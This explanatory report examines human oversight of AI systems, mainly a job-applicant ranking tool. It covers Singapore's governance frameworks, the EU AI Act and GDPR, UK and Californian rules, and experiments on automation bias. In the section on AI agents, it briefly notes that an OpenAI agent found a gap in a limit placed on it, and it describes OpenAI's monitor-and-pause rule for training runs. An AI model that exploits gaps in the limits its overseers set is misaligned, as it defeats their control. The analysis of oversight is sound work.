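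At three minutes a file, a recruiter in the loop needs 20 hours to read all 400 applications, which uses up much of the time the employer bought the tool to save. Even a careful recruiter will not notice from single files that the tool selects 50% of one group and 20% of another, because those rates only appear when somebody adds up the results.

On-the-loop oversight takes less work because the recruiter reads only the cases the tool flags as doubtful. If it flags 40, the recruiter can read them in two hours. But the flags usually depend on the tool's confidence, so the recruiter never sees applicants it has misjudged with high confidence. Reading a random sample of the unflagged files can catch some of these errors. Suppose the tool has wrongly rejected 18 of the 360 applicants it did not flag. A recruiter who spends an hour reading 20 of those 360 files has about a 65% chance of finding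 at least one of the 18, which would be a good reason to hold the batch and read more.

The head of human resources can see the gap between 50% and 20%, ask the provider to explain it and suspend the tool. But they cannot tell from the quarterly figures that the tool rejected an experienced baker because it could not parse a foreign diploma, and by the time of the review somebody else has the job.

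### Choosing and combining the models

Singapore's data protection regulator, the PDPC, published the best-known method for choosing a type of oversight in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (second edition, January 2020). The framework asks an organisation to place each use of AI on a grid by the severity and probability of harm from a wrong decision. The options are human-in-the-loop, human-over-the-loop (the framework's name for human-on-the-loop) and human-out-of-the-loop, where nobody can override the system.

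In the PDPC's worked example, an online shop wants to recommend food products automatically. A bad recommendation does little harm because the customer can ignore it, so the shop can leave humans out of the loop, provided it reviews this choice regularly. The grid doesn't assign a model to each of its four cells. The PDPC's shorter guide, *Responsible AI made easy for organisations* (2020), has a diagram linking the level of human involvement to the severity and probability of harm.

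The ranking tool does not rate "low" on either axis. In the earlier example, it found 80% of suitable applicants, so one suitable person in five missed out. Losing one interview may be bearable, but an applicant whose CV the tool misreads could lose interviews at every large employer in town if they all use it.

The cell for severe but improbable harm is the hardest to handle. A person who has approved thousands of harmless outputs is less likely to notice a harmful one, so requiring human approval may be less effective than a firm limit on what the system can do. For safety-critical systems, the PDPC recommends that a person be able to take control, or that the system be able to shut down safely where human control is not possible.

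The PDPC names further factors, including whether the harm is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. It considers a human in the loop unfeasible in high-speed financial trading. In Principle reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that companies should generally adapt the system when speed conflicts with oversight, and that real oversight may require some loss of efficiency. Both can be right about different systems. An emergency brake that waits for approval is useless, but no employer needs to reject 380 people within seconds, and holding the emails for a day does almost no harm.

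In Principle's article proposes a rule based on reversibility. An organisation should always keep human-in-command authority and normally add on-the-loop monitoring. If an output cannot be reversed, a person should review each case before it takes effect. The article's example is software that watches several thousand students during an exam and removes those it suspects of cheating. A removed student cannot sit the exam again, so a person should check each case first. If outputs are reversible, it may be enough to review selected ones afterwards, such as those that people challenge.

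An employer can reverse a rejection while interview slots remain, but hardly ever after someone else has signed the contract. For the ranking tool, this suggests combining types of oversight. The recruiter approves every invitation, and reads the flagged files and a random sample before any rejections go out. A colleague outside recruitment checks the logs each week. The head of human resources sees the figures for each group and can suspend the tool. Article 14 of the AI Act and Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, limit how far an employer can depart from this arrangement.

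The colleague is there because the recruiter both approves decisions and oversees the tool. Baum and Laux recommend separate layers of oversight for individual decisions, overall patterns and legal compliance, so that somebody keeps a critical distance. They also ask whether a person could have reached the same judgement without the system. A judge who weighs a risk score against other evidence could have. A clinician who has worked with an intensive-care warning system for years may have absorbed its criteria for danger, and may keep applying them even when overriding an alert. The same could happen to a recruiter who has read CVs in the tool's order for years. Having the recruiter judge some of the files before seeing their scores would at least reveal disagreements.

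Different parts of one product can also need different oversight models. Suade Labs, a financial software company that the PDPC describes, keeps a human in the loop for regulatory analysis, where mistakes are expensive and interpreting the results takes expertise. It uses human-over-the-loop oversight when tuning the balance between false alarms and missed cases.

### When agents act faster than people can review

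AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps with little supervision, make all these forms of oversight harder. A recruitment agent might search for candidates, write to them, score their replies and book interviews overnight. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital development authority, IMDA, warns that agents can cause harm before anyone detects an unauthorised action. Asking people to approve every step does little to prevent this, because it leads to alert fatigue and automation bias.

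The IMDA describes four levels of human involvement. A person may approve every action, work alongside the agent and approve significant steps, approve only critical steps, or observe and perhaps audit the actions later. It recommends requiring approval before actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or unusual for the agent. Irreversible actions include deleting data, making a payment and sending a message to someone outside the organisation.

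Dayos, an automation company in the IMDA's case studies, applies three different controls to its internal IT requests, depending on severity, reversibility and whether human review is realistic. An agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a repair and an engineer has to approve it. The agent is barred from handling the remaining 10%, including security changes, and this ban relies less on human attention than the other two controls.

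An approval can also turn from a gate into a limit set in advance. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese company Tencent, a user who approves a type of shell command can approve it permanently for that project. Later commands of that type then normally run without human review. As a partial safeguard, CodeBuddy requires fresh approval when a later command looks suspicious.

Baum and Laux expect anticipatory control to remain workable where agents act too fast for people to react. This is plausible, but the limits are only as good as the foresight of whoever sets them. OpenAI's stored copy of the web was one such limit, and its agent found the gap in it.

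What happens when nobody responds therefore matters a great deal. The IMDA advises organisations to refuse an agent's action by default if the approval system fails or the supervisor is unreachable. OpenAI introduced a comparable rule after an earlier two-week pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its automated monitors are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the training run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The run continues by default until the alert, but needs staff clearance to continue after the time is up. A fast agent can still do a lot in an hour, so the rule works best alongside limits on what the agent can access.

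Recruitment allows more time to wait for a human response. X0PA, a recruitment software company in the IMDA's case studies, uses agents for much of the work but requires human approval at the shortlist and final selection stages. It trains users to watch for unusual career paths, which its agents may misread. An employer could add the IMDA's default to such a system, so that if no recruiter responds by, say, noon on Friday, the rejections stay unsent.

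## What does the law require of the person who oversees an AI system?

Holding rejections back until a recruiter responds helps applicants only if the recruiter actually considers them. Suppose the tool proposes a shortlist of 20 people from the 400 applicants, and the recruiter approves it in four minutes without opening a file. The EU's AI Act requires the company that supplies the tool and the employer to make effective oversight possible between them. Under EU data protection law, and under newer rules in the UK and California, what the law requires depends on whether a person took a real part in the decision.

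### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The provider's basic duty under paragraph 1 of *Article 14* is to build a system that people can "effectively" oversee, but the article does not define "effectively". A provider might say that a working override button is enough, while an authority might expect evidence that recruiters who use the button catch a fair share of bad rankings. The wording slightly favours the provider because it concerns what people *can* do with the system, but oversight is hard to call effective if nobody has time to press the button.

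Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. This includes risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The obvious misuse of a ranking tool is to treat the list as a cut-off. The provider may intend recruiters to read well down the list, but a recruiter with 20 interview slots will often stop at the 20th name. A provider that knows this would have a weak defence if it had only put a warning in the manual.

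Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. In a hiring system, for example, the provider could hide the score until the recruiter has noted a first impression, and the deployer could have a second recruiter check 20 rejected files each week. A provider could also ship a product with few built-in measures and a long list of instructions, leaving most of the oversight work to deployers.

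Paragraph 4 lists five abilities for the overseer, from understanding the system's limits to stopping it in a safe state. They include deciding not to use the system in a particular case. The provider must enable these abilities "as appropriate and proportionate", but the paragraph doesn't oblige the recruiter to use them. The item on automation bias requires especially little, because a recruiter can be fully aware of the bias and still approve the list in four minutes.

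Paragraph 5 is much stricter but applies much more narrowly. It requires two people to check a match made by remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces in a crowd with a database. Both must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and they must verify the match separately. If each would wrongly confirm one false match in five, and they judge independently, only one false match in 25 gets past both. If the second person sees the first one's answer and tends to agree, the share that gets past both rises towards one in five.

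EU or national law can lift the two-person rule as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. A false match in these fields can lead to arrest or deportation, so the article's strongest oversight duty can be removed where it would matter most. The rule never applies to the ranking tool, so one recruiter is enough to oversee it.

### The employer's share

Article 26(2) requires the employer to give its overseers "the necessary support", in addition to competence, training and authority. An employer could train its recruiters well and give them formal power to change any ranking, but then set a target of five vacancies a day when the files for one vacancy take 20 hours to read. The Act doesn't specify how much time overseers must have, but it would be difficult to argue that these recruiters have the necessary support.

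An overseer can also have formal authority that is hard to use in practice. If a recruiter has to write a justification for every departure from the ranking but none for following it, the employer has in effect discouraged disagreement. The Act lets employers organise their own staff and resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so an inspector would have to judge such arrangements case by case.

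The two articles leave a gap in the case of the recruiter who just clicks through. If the provider built good controls and the employer chose, trained and supported the recruiter properly, both may have met their oversight duties even though no oversight took place. The employer could still be liable, because Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the system's instructions and monitor its operation. If the instructions tell recruiters to open files before approving a list, a log full of four-minute approvals is evidence against the employer. The recruiter personally faces no fine under the Act.

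### What the draft standard would make testable

A European standard on human oversight is meant to explain in more detail what "effectively" and "necessary" mean. The draft, prEN 18229-3, is not specific to any sector and is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The German standards institute DIN published an English version in August 2026. Because the standard is still a draft, following it does not yet give a provider the presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard carries.

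The contents list, published as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), shows how the drafters have divided up the subject. The headings in the left column below come from that list. The tests on the right illustrate what an inspector could check under each heading, based on the ordinary meaning of the heading.

| Heading in the draft | A possible test on the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Reaction timeframe | Is there time to read the doubtful files before the rejections go out? |
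| Retrospective review measures | Do last month's logs show each score and what the recruiter did with it? |
| Alert-triggered intervention measures | Does a CV that the tool cannot parse raise an alert, and does anyone respond? |
| Continuous monitoring measures | Can somebody see the selection rates for each group while the tool is running? |
| Testing for automation bias | How many deliberately wrong rankings do recruiters accept? |
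| Disregard | Can the recruiter set the score aside and decide from the CV? |
| Override | Can the recruiter replace the tool's ranking with another one? |
| Reverse | Can the recruiter undo a rejection that the tool has already recorded? |
| Safe state transition | If someone stops the tool halfway through a batch, do all messages stay unsent? |

Putting numbers on reaction time can show whether an overseer has enough time to act. In the earlier example of a one-day hold, suppose the tool finishes its batch at three on Thursday afternoon and the emails go out at noon on Friday. A recruiter who works until five, and again from nine the next morning, has five hours. That is plenty of time to cancel a message, but only enough to read 100 of the 400 files at three minutes each. Whether the hold is long enough depends on what the recruiter is supposed to do during it, and a provider would have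 to state this before anyone could test the hold. The draft also has separate headings for "overload and conflict" and for cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible.

Article 14 lists disregarding, overriding and reversing an output as a single item, while the draft gives each its own heading. Separating them matters in practice because a tool might let the recruiter ignore a score but not correct it. The wrong score would then stay in the system and might be used again when the applicant seeks another job.

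The three categories of oversight measure are retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. All three describe someone who watches and steps in, and there is no separate category for approving every decision. The closest match is the part on remote biometric identification, which has headings on technical measures to prevent unreviewed identifications and on the independence of the reviewers. For other systems, the list fits the view of human oversight as the power to intervene better than the view that a person must approve each decision.

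Some headings also concern the temptation for providers to leave everything to the deployer. They cover the conditions for measures that the deployer implements, the documentation of those measures, and limits on residual risk. How much a provider can still hand over will depend on how strict the limits are.

### Practical measures from Spain

Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), has issued a guide to human oversight without waiting for the standard. The guide grew out of the country's regulatory sandbox, where companies try out compliance together with the authorities. It is not binding, and the agency intends to update it as the standards develop. It works through two invented cases, a system that proposes social aid for families and a smart insulin pump.

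Its most useful idea is a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs to test whether people notice them. In the insulin example, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark it and enter the right dose. The provider supplies the function, and the deployer runs it before launch and in training. AESIA restricts it to test environments because a planted error in live use could lead to a real mistake.

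An employer could run this test with old applications, some of which the tool has ranked far too low. Someone who notices only half of all bad rankings still has an 88% chance of catching at least one of three, so passing a test with three planted errors and a pass mark of one is weak evidence that a recruiter notices most errors. With 20 planted errors and a pass mark of 16, the same person passes less than 1% of the time, while someone who notices 90% of errors passes about 96% of the time. Even then, recruiters who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than they do in their daily work.

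AESIA also recommends that the system record both the action it proposed in each case and the action the responsible person finally took. These records can help an employer identify a recruiter who approves the tool's shortlists without reviewing them. If the final shortlists match the proposed ones exactly across 50 vacancies, the employer ought to find out why. The match alone doesn't prove a lack of review, because an excellent tool would also leave recruiters little to change, but it is strong evidence if the recruiter also spent very little time on each list.

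The guide is stricter than most about the form of oversight. For high-risk uses, it usually recommends that a person validate each action, even at high volumes. It doesn't particularly recommend human-on-the-loop oversight, which it defines narrowly as intervention after the event, because harm to people's rights may be difficult to reverse. An official should therefore confirm each family's amount in the aid system, which is sensible for a few dozen families a week. With 400 applications per vacancy, reviewers who must validate everything are likely to click through quickly unless the employer also pays for the hours a proper review takes.

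The guide also calls for organisational measures, including a governance structure with business managers, technicians, lawyers and auditors, and training that ends in an assessment. In the insulin case, the deployer pays special attention to training when a new version changes the data or the model. Under any model of oversight, people must be able to deactivate the system immediately, and the guide pairs this with a business continuity plan. The employer's plan would set out who reads the CVs while the tool is off.

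### Approving the shortlist does not take the tool out of the rules

The employer's tool is high-risk even if it only advises and a human makes the decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on whether the provider intends the system for one of the sensitive uses listed in the Act, and human involvement does not change that intended use. The draft treats human oversight as a legal requirement for high-risk systems, so having it does not exempt a system from the category.

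Human involvement can still matter indirectly. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider exempt a system on the sensitive list if it is meant only for

1. a narrow procedural task,
2. improving the result of a human activity that is already complete,
3. detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it, or
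4. a preparatory task.

How people work with a system may help show that it fits one of these descriptions. A program that converts CVs into a common format, or sorts degrees into standard categories without evaluating them, could qualify.

The ranking tool does not qualify for the exemption. The European Commission does not regard scoring or ranking as a narrow procedural task, or a specific recommendation about a case as preparatory. The recruiter has not completed any work for the tool to improve. Most importantly, the tool profiles applicants when it scores their suitability, and the exemption never covers a system that profiles people, meaning that it uses personal data to evaluate or predict things such as their performance at work.

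Rearranging the product also does little to help a provider avoid the high-risk classification. Under the draft, a module that extracts skills, another that compares them with the job and a third that sorts the results together count as one system. A provider could instead have recruiters choose first and the software then flag departures from past practice. In a similar case in the draft, the system remains high-risk because it evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

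This position is somewhat unsatisfying because careful oversight earns no relief. An employer whose recruiters read every file gets the same classification as one whose recruiters read none. The best answer is that a provider has to classify its product before selling it, when nobody knows how a given recruiter will behave and a promise of human review is easy to make. In another of the draft's examples, software gives applicants risk scores after background checks. Human review is "formally part of the process", but in practice the scores heavily influence who advances.

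The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) gave 23 July as the end of the consultation. As far as the public record shows, the Commission had not adopted a final version by the start of December. Even the final text will not bind anyone, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the duties of providers and deployers, which will matter more for the recruiter's daily work.

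### When has a person really taken part?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are allowed only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The article does not apply if a human is genuinely involved in the decision. This gives employers a reason to place someone at the end of the process, and it costs them least if that person just clicks to approve the system's output.

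Guidelines on automated decisions from European data protection authorities, revised in 2018, say that a token gesture does not count as human oversight. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A reviewer who approves 20 names in four minutes fails to meet at least the last of these standards.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection. The agency, which knew how the score was calculated, could say it had made no decision, and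 the bank could point to its human decision-maker without knowing how the score was calculated.

It seems fair to apply the same reasoning to recruitment, although the case concerned credit and a score from an independent agency. If so, an employer who almost automatically invites the top 20 applicants cannot rely on the recruiter's signature. A software company that only processes applications on the employer's instructions differs from an independent agency, and the automated decision would then probably be the employer's own.

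The 380 people who did not make the shortlist have the stronger case, because a recruiter can take a meaningful part in some decisions about a vacancy and no part in others. A conscientious recruiter might study the 20 proposed candidates for an hour, phone two of them and strike out three, which is real involvement in the decisions about those 20. But if nobody opened the other files, the tool's ranking alone decided the outcome for the remaining 380.

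The employer would probably find it hard to argue that the automated rejections were necessary for a contract. The 2018 guidelines accept that full automation may be necessary to draw up a shortlist when a popular employer receives tens of thousands of applications, but this employer received only four hundred.

Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025 as part of a package to simplify digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would shift the article away from "a prohibition with limited exceptions". In April 2026, the presidency of the Council, where the member states negotiate, put forward a compromise that keeps the prohibition. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a new recital would clarify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract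 even if a human could also have made it. That clarification would help the employer with 400 applications.

The compromise then stalled. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reported that the member states' ambassadors were due to approve a negotiating text, but the item disappeared from their agenda. That left it to the Irish presidency, which began in July 2026. A separate law changed the AI Act that July, but the EU had not amended Article 22 by the summer, so its original wording applies until a new text passes.

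### The British and Californian tests

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose relevant provisions took effect in February 2026, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision comes from profiling. If a shortlist consists entirely of a tool's suitability scores, that factor weighs against finding meaningful involvement. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

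But failing the British test has milder consequences for an employer than failing the European one. The Act generally permits significant automated decisions, but tightly limits those that rely on especially sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin. The employer must tell applicants about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It can usually automate the rejection and deal with complaints afterwards, whereas in the EU it first needs one of the three exceptions.

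California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete definition of the three. Its rules on automated decision-making technology, which employers already using such technology must follow from 1 January 2027, apply to businesses above certain thresholds when a tool replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, including in hiring. A human is involved only if that person

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision,
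- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information, and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

All three conditions must hold. A court or regulator could check the first from training records, the second from logs of opened files and the third from the employer's procedures, so this definition is the easiest to test against evidence. But "any other relevant information" is vague, and one employer might take it to mean the whole CV while another takes it to mean a two-line summary by the same tool.

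The tests give different results for a recruiter who approves the 20 names in four minutes and one who knows how the tool works, reads the 20 files and a sample of the rest, and can change the list.

| Test | Approves in four minutes | Reads the 20 files and a sample |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act classification | High-risk | High-risk |
| Article 14 (provider) | Depends on the tool's design | Depends on the tool's design |
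| Article 26(2) (employer) | Doubtful if time, training or authority was lacking | Probably met |
| GDPR Article 22 | Probably solely automated | Human decision for the files read, doubtful for the others |
| UK Act | Probably no meaningful involvement | Meaningful for the files read, doubtful for the others |
| California | Fails the second condition | Meets all three for the files read, doubtful for the others |

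The second recruiter's sample is good oversight of the tool because it can reveal that the ranking is unreliable, which is the aim of the AI Act's oversight rules. But it doesn't fix the decisions about unread files, which no person considered.

### What a rejected applicant can demand

Where the GDPR allows a solely automated decision because of a contract or consent, the applicant has the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Human intervention has to mean a fresh review by someone who can change the outcome, so a recruiter who only reruns the tool and reports the same score has not provided it.

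Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. It covers most of the sensitive uses on the Act's list, including recruitment. The right applies when the deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly and meaningfully explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the right. It also depends on the high-risk classification, which takes effect for recruitment tools in December 2027.

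Under the GDPR, applicants can already ask for meaningful information about the logic of a solely automated decision. In a February 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court of Justice decided that this includes the procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. One acceptable way is to tell people how much the result would have changed if their data had been different. AESIA similarly recommends that its aid system tell families why it turned them down and under what conditions it would have accepted them. An applicant might be told that the tool counted only two of the three years of bakery experience the advert asked for, because it could not read the foreign certificate for the third.

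Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so an employer cannot avoid it by having a recruiter approve the list. But the article gives no right to a new decision. An applicant whose file a recruiter actually considered, however briefly, may therefore learn that the tool misread the certificate but have no right under either article to make the employer reconsider. Anti-discrimination law might help if the error is linked to, say, ethnic origin, and the GDPR lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected, but neither guarantees an interview.

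## Do human overseers catch the errors they are meant to catch?

Most of these rules assume that a competent person reviewing an application will notice when the tool has misjudged it. Researchers have tested this assumption in hiring and medicine, and there are some figures from real workplaces. Overseers catch some errors but miss many. They also overturn correct outputs, a problem that Article 14 doesn't mention.

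### Hiring with a biased adviser

The experiment closest to the ranking tool comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran it in 2023 and describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the applicants. They added up sets of four numbers for five minutes, and played a game that showed how much borrowed money they would pay back.

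The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality among its inputs, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version did not use gender or nationality.

Finally, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw grades from the fair version and a third saw grades from the generic one. The researchers told them which version they had, and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had picked performed well.

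Participants picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance, even when the grades were two steps apart. They followed the discriminatory version as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Most would have earned significantly more by following either version every time.

The AI's grades still affected whom the professionals chose. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair version of the AI and became a preference for men with the generic version, which also disadvantaged Italian applicants. The professionals ignored much of the useful advice, yet their choices still reflected the AI's bias.

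Interviews with 13 of the participants help explain this. They saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests before their own view of fairness. They thought they could judge "soft" qualities better than software. They also wanted guidance on when to override the software, and complained that they never found out whether a decision had been right. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

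The professionals knew only six facts about each applicant, so the experiment probably understates what recruiters can add when they have a full CV and can make phone calls. But few providers would warn a buyer that their product discriminates, and in this experiment even an explicit warning made no measurable difference. Automation bias also occurs in recruitment. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-based preselection of job applicants, found that how thoroughly people checked the AI's suggestions affected the quality of their decisions.

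### When does review do more good than harm?

A simple formula covers both kinds of failure. Let e be the system's error rate, h the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of its correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns. Review reduces the total number of errors only if

h × e > f × (1 − e)

A system that gets 5% of 10,000 decisions wrong makes 500 errors and 9,500 correct decisions. A reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors removes 200, but if the same reviewer also overturns 3% of the correct decisions, that adds 285. The total rises to 585, and the reviewer would have to correct 57% of the system's errors to keep it at 500.

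The break-even point depends heavily on how good the system is. The table keeps f at 3%.

| System's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Right decisions wrongly overturned | Share of errors the reviewer must catch to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 270 | 27% |
| 5% | 500 | 285 | 57% |
| 2% | 200 | 294 | Impossible |
| 1% | 100 | 297 | Impossible |

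If a system's error rate is below about 2.9%, even a reviewer who catches every error will introduce more errors than they remove, unless they also overturn a smaller share of correct outputs. A reviewer who overturns right and wrong outputs equally often helps only if the system is wrong more than half the time. The professionals in the hiring experiment may have been close to this pattern, since they went against the better grade almost half the time and earned no more with AI than without it.

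The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. In the earlier example, the ranking tool wrongly rejected 18 of 360 applicants, which is also 5%. A recruiter with the same h and f who read all 360 files would rescue about seven suitable people and invite about ten unsuitable ones. An employer could reasonably accept ten wasted interviews to find seven good applicants. With these figures, review is worthwhile if missing an error is more than about 1.4 times as bad as overturning a correct output. The case for review is weaker if the number of interviews is fixed, because someone invited by mistake may take a suitable person's place.

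### What doctors do with wrong advice

Medicine has the best data on h and f, because doctors can often establish the right answer later. In an experiment at Peking University Third Hospital, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals read the same 200 knee scans with and without an AI system that looks for a torn ligament. The two rounds were held two weeks apart, in random order. The clinicians' accuracy was 87.2% without the AI and 96.4% with it. But in 132 of the 8,000 assisted readings, a clinician who was right without the AI accepted its wrong diagnosis, and these cases made up 45.5% of all mistakes made with the AI. The researchers interviewed some of the clinicians, all of whom denied that the AI had misled them.

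The study's figures are encouraging for human oversight, although the researchers called automation bias a serious problem. The AI was wrong in about 9% of the readings, and clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in about two-thirds of those (h ≈ 67%). When the AI was right, clinicians were wrong less than 1% of the time (f ≈ 0.7%). This puts h far above the break-even point of roughly 7%. The conditions were favourable, since the clinicians could examine the scan themselves, saw how confident the AI was, and had seen examples of its mistakes beforehand.

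*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong suggestions made radiologists much less accurate at reading mammograms. The 27 radiologists read 50 images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 80% of images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did better, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%, which means they failed to correct more than half of the wrong suggestions.

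*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

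The researchers attribute the gap to automation bias, but the trial's design can't fully establish this. It had no comparison group working without AI, so part of the gap may be the benefit of the good advice that the other group received. A simulated study of 223 health professionals did make this comparison. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong AI advice pushed their accuracy significantly below its level without AI.

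Doctors can also give good AI advice too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites work by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance for this reason.

Most of these experiments may overstate how well overseers catch errors, because the errors were more frequent than they should be in a product on the market. The planted errors affected 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cases for one group in Pakistan. People are more likely to miss rare things than common ones. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

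In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, the researchers could not tell from doctors' notes which doctors had used the chatbot. This counts against the idea that doctors copy its assessments. But the notes would look the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, so the result doesn't show that they checked its assessments.

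### What hundreds of experiments add up to

The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences are in Hedges' g, where 1 is roughly one standard deviation. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

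The average combines two opposite effects. When people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone by 0.54. People made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, so many of them directly test human review.

A set of experiments by Cabrera and colleagues illustrates this. The interface stayed the same across the following two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time in both.

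| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves and when to trust the machine. If so, an employer should choose overseers who can judge applications well without the tool, rather than people who have only ever worked with its rankings.

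In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, pooling 420 papers, almost all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but trailed whichever of people alone or AI alone did better by 0.35. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the team checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the details may contain mistakes. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the second figure is less certain than the first. Still, the earlier analysis found the same pattern, which is striking given how much the technology had changed.

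The law can have reasons to require human oversight even where AI is more accurate. Average accuracy can improve while one group of applicants fares worse, and the law protects individual rights as well as average outcomes. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives two more reasons to involve a person. A person can answer for the decision, and can respond with empathy to circumstances that the system does not take into account. But an employer who relies on these reasons should say so, and shouldn't claim without evidence that the recruiter catches errors.

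### Overseers at work

Poland provides a rare figure on how often public service staff overrule software. According to GISWatch, a yearbook on digital rights, Polish job centres used software between 2014 and 2019 to sort unemployed people into groups that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an article about the decision to scrap the system, show that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason was that they lacked time to consider the decision, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors.

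A low override rate may just reflect an accurate system, but it sets an upper limit on h. If clerks change 1% of results and the system is wrong in 5% of cases, they correct at most a fifth of its errors, even if every change is right. An employer can calculate the same limit for the ranking tool from its logs and an independent estimate of the tool's error rate.

The time reviewers spend on each case can show even more clearly whether they are checking it. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged the requests because the treatment did not match those listed for the diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the rejections in batches. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. The software was a fairly simple matching program,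 not modern AI, but no doctor can assess a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, whatever produced the recommendation.

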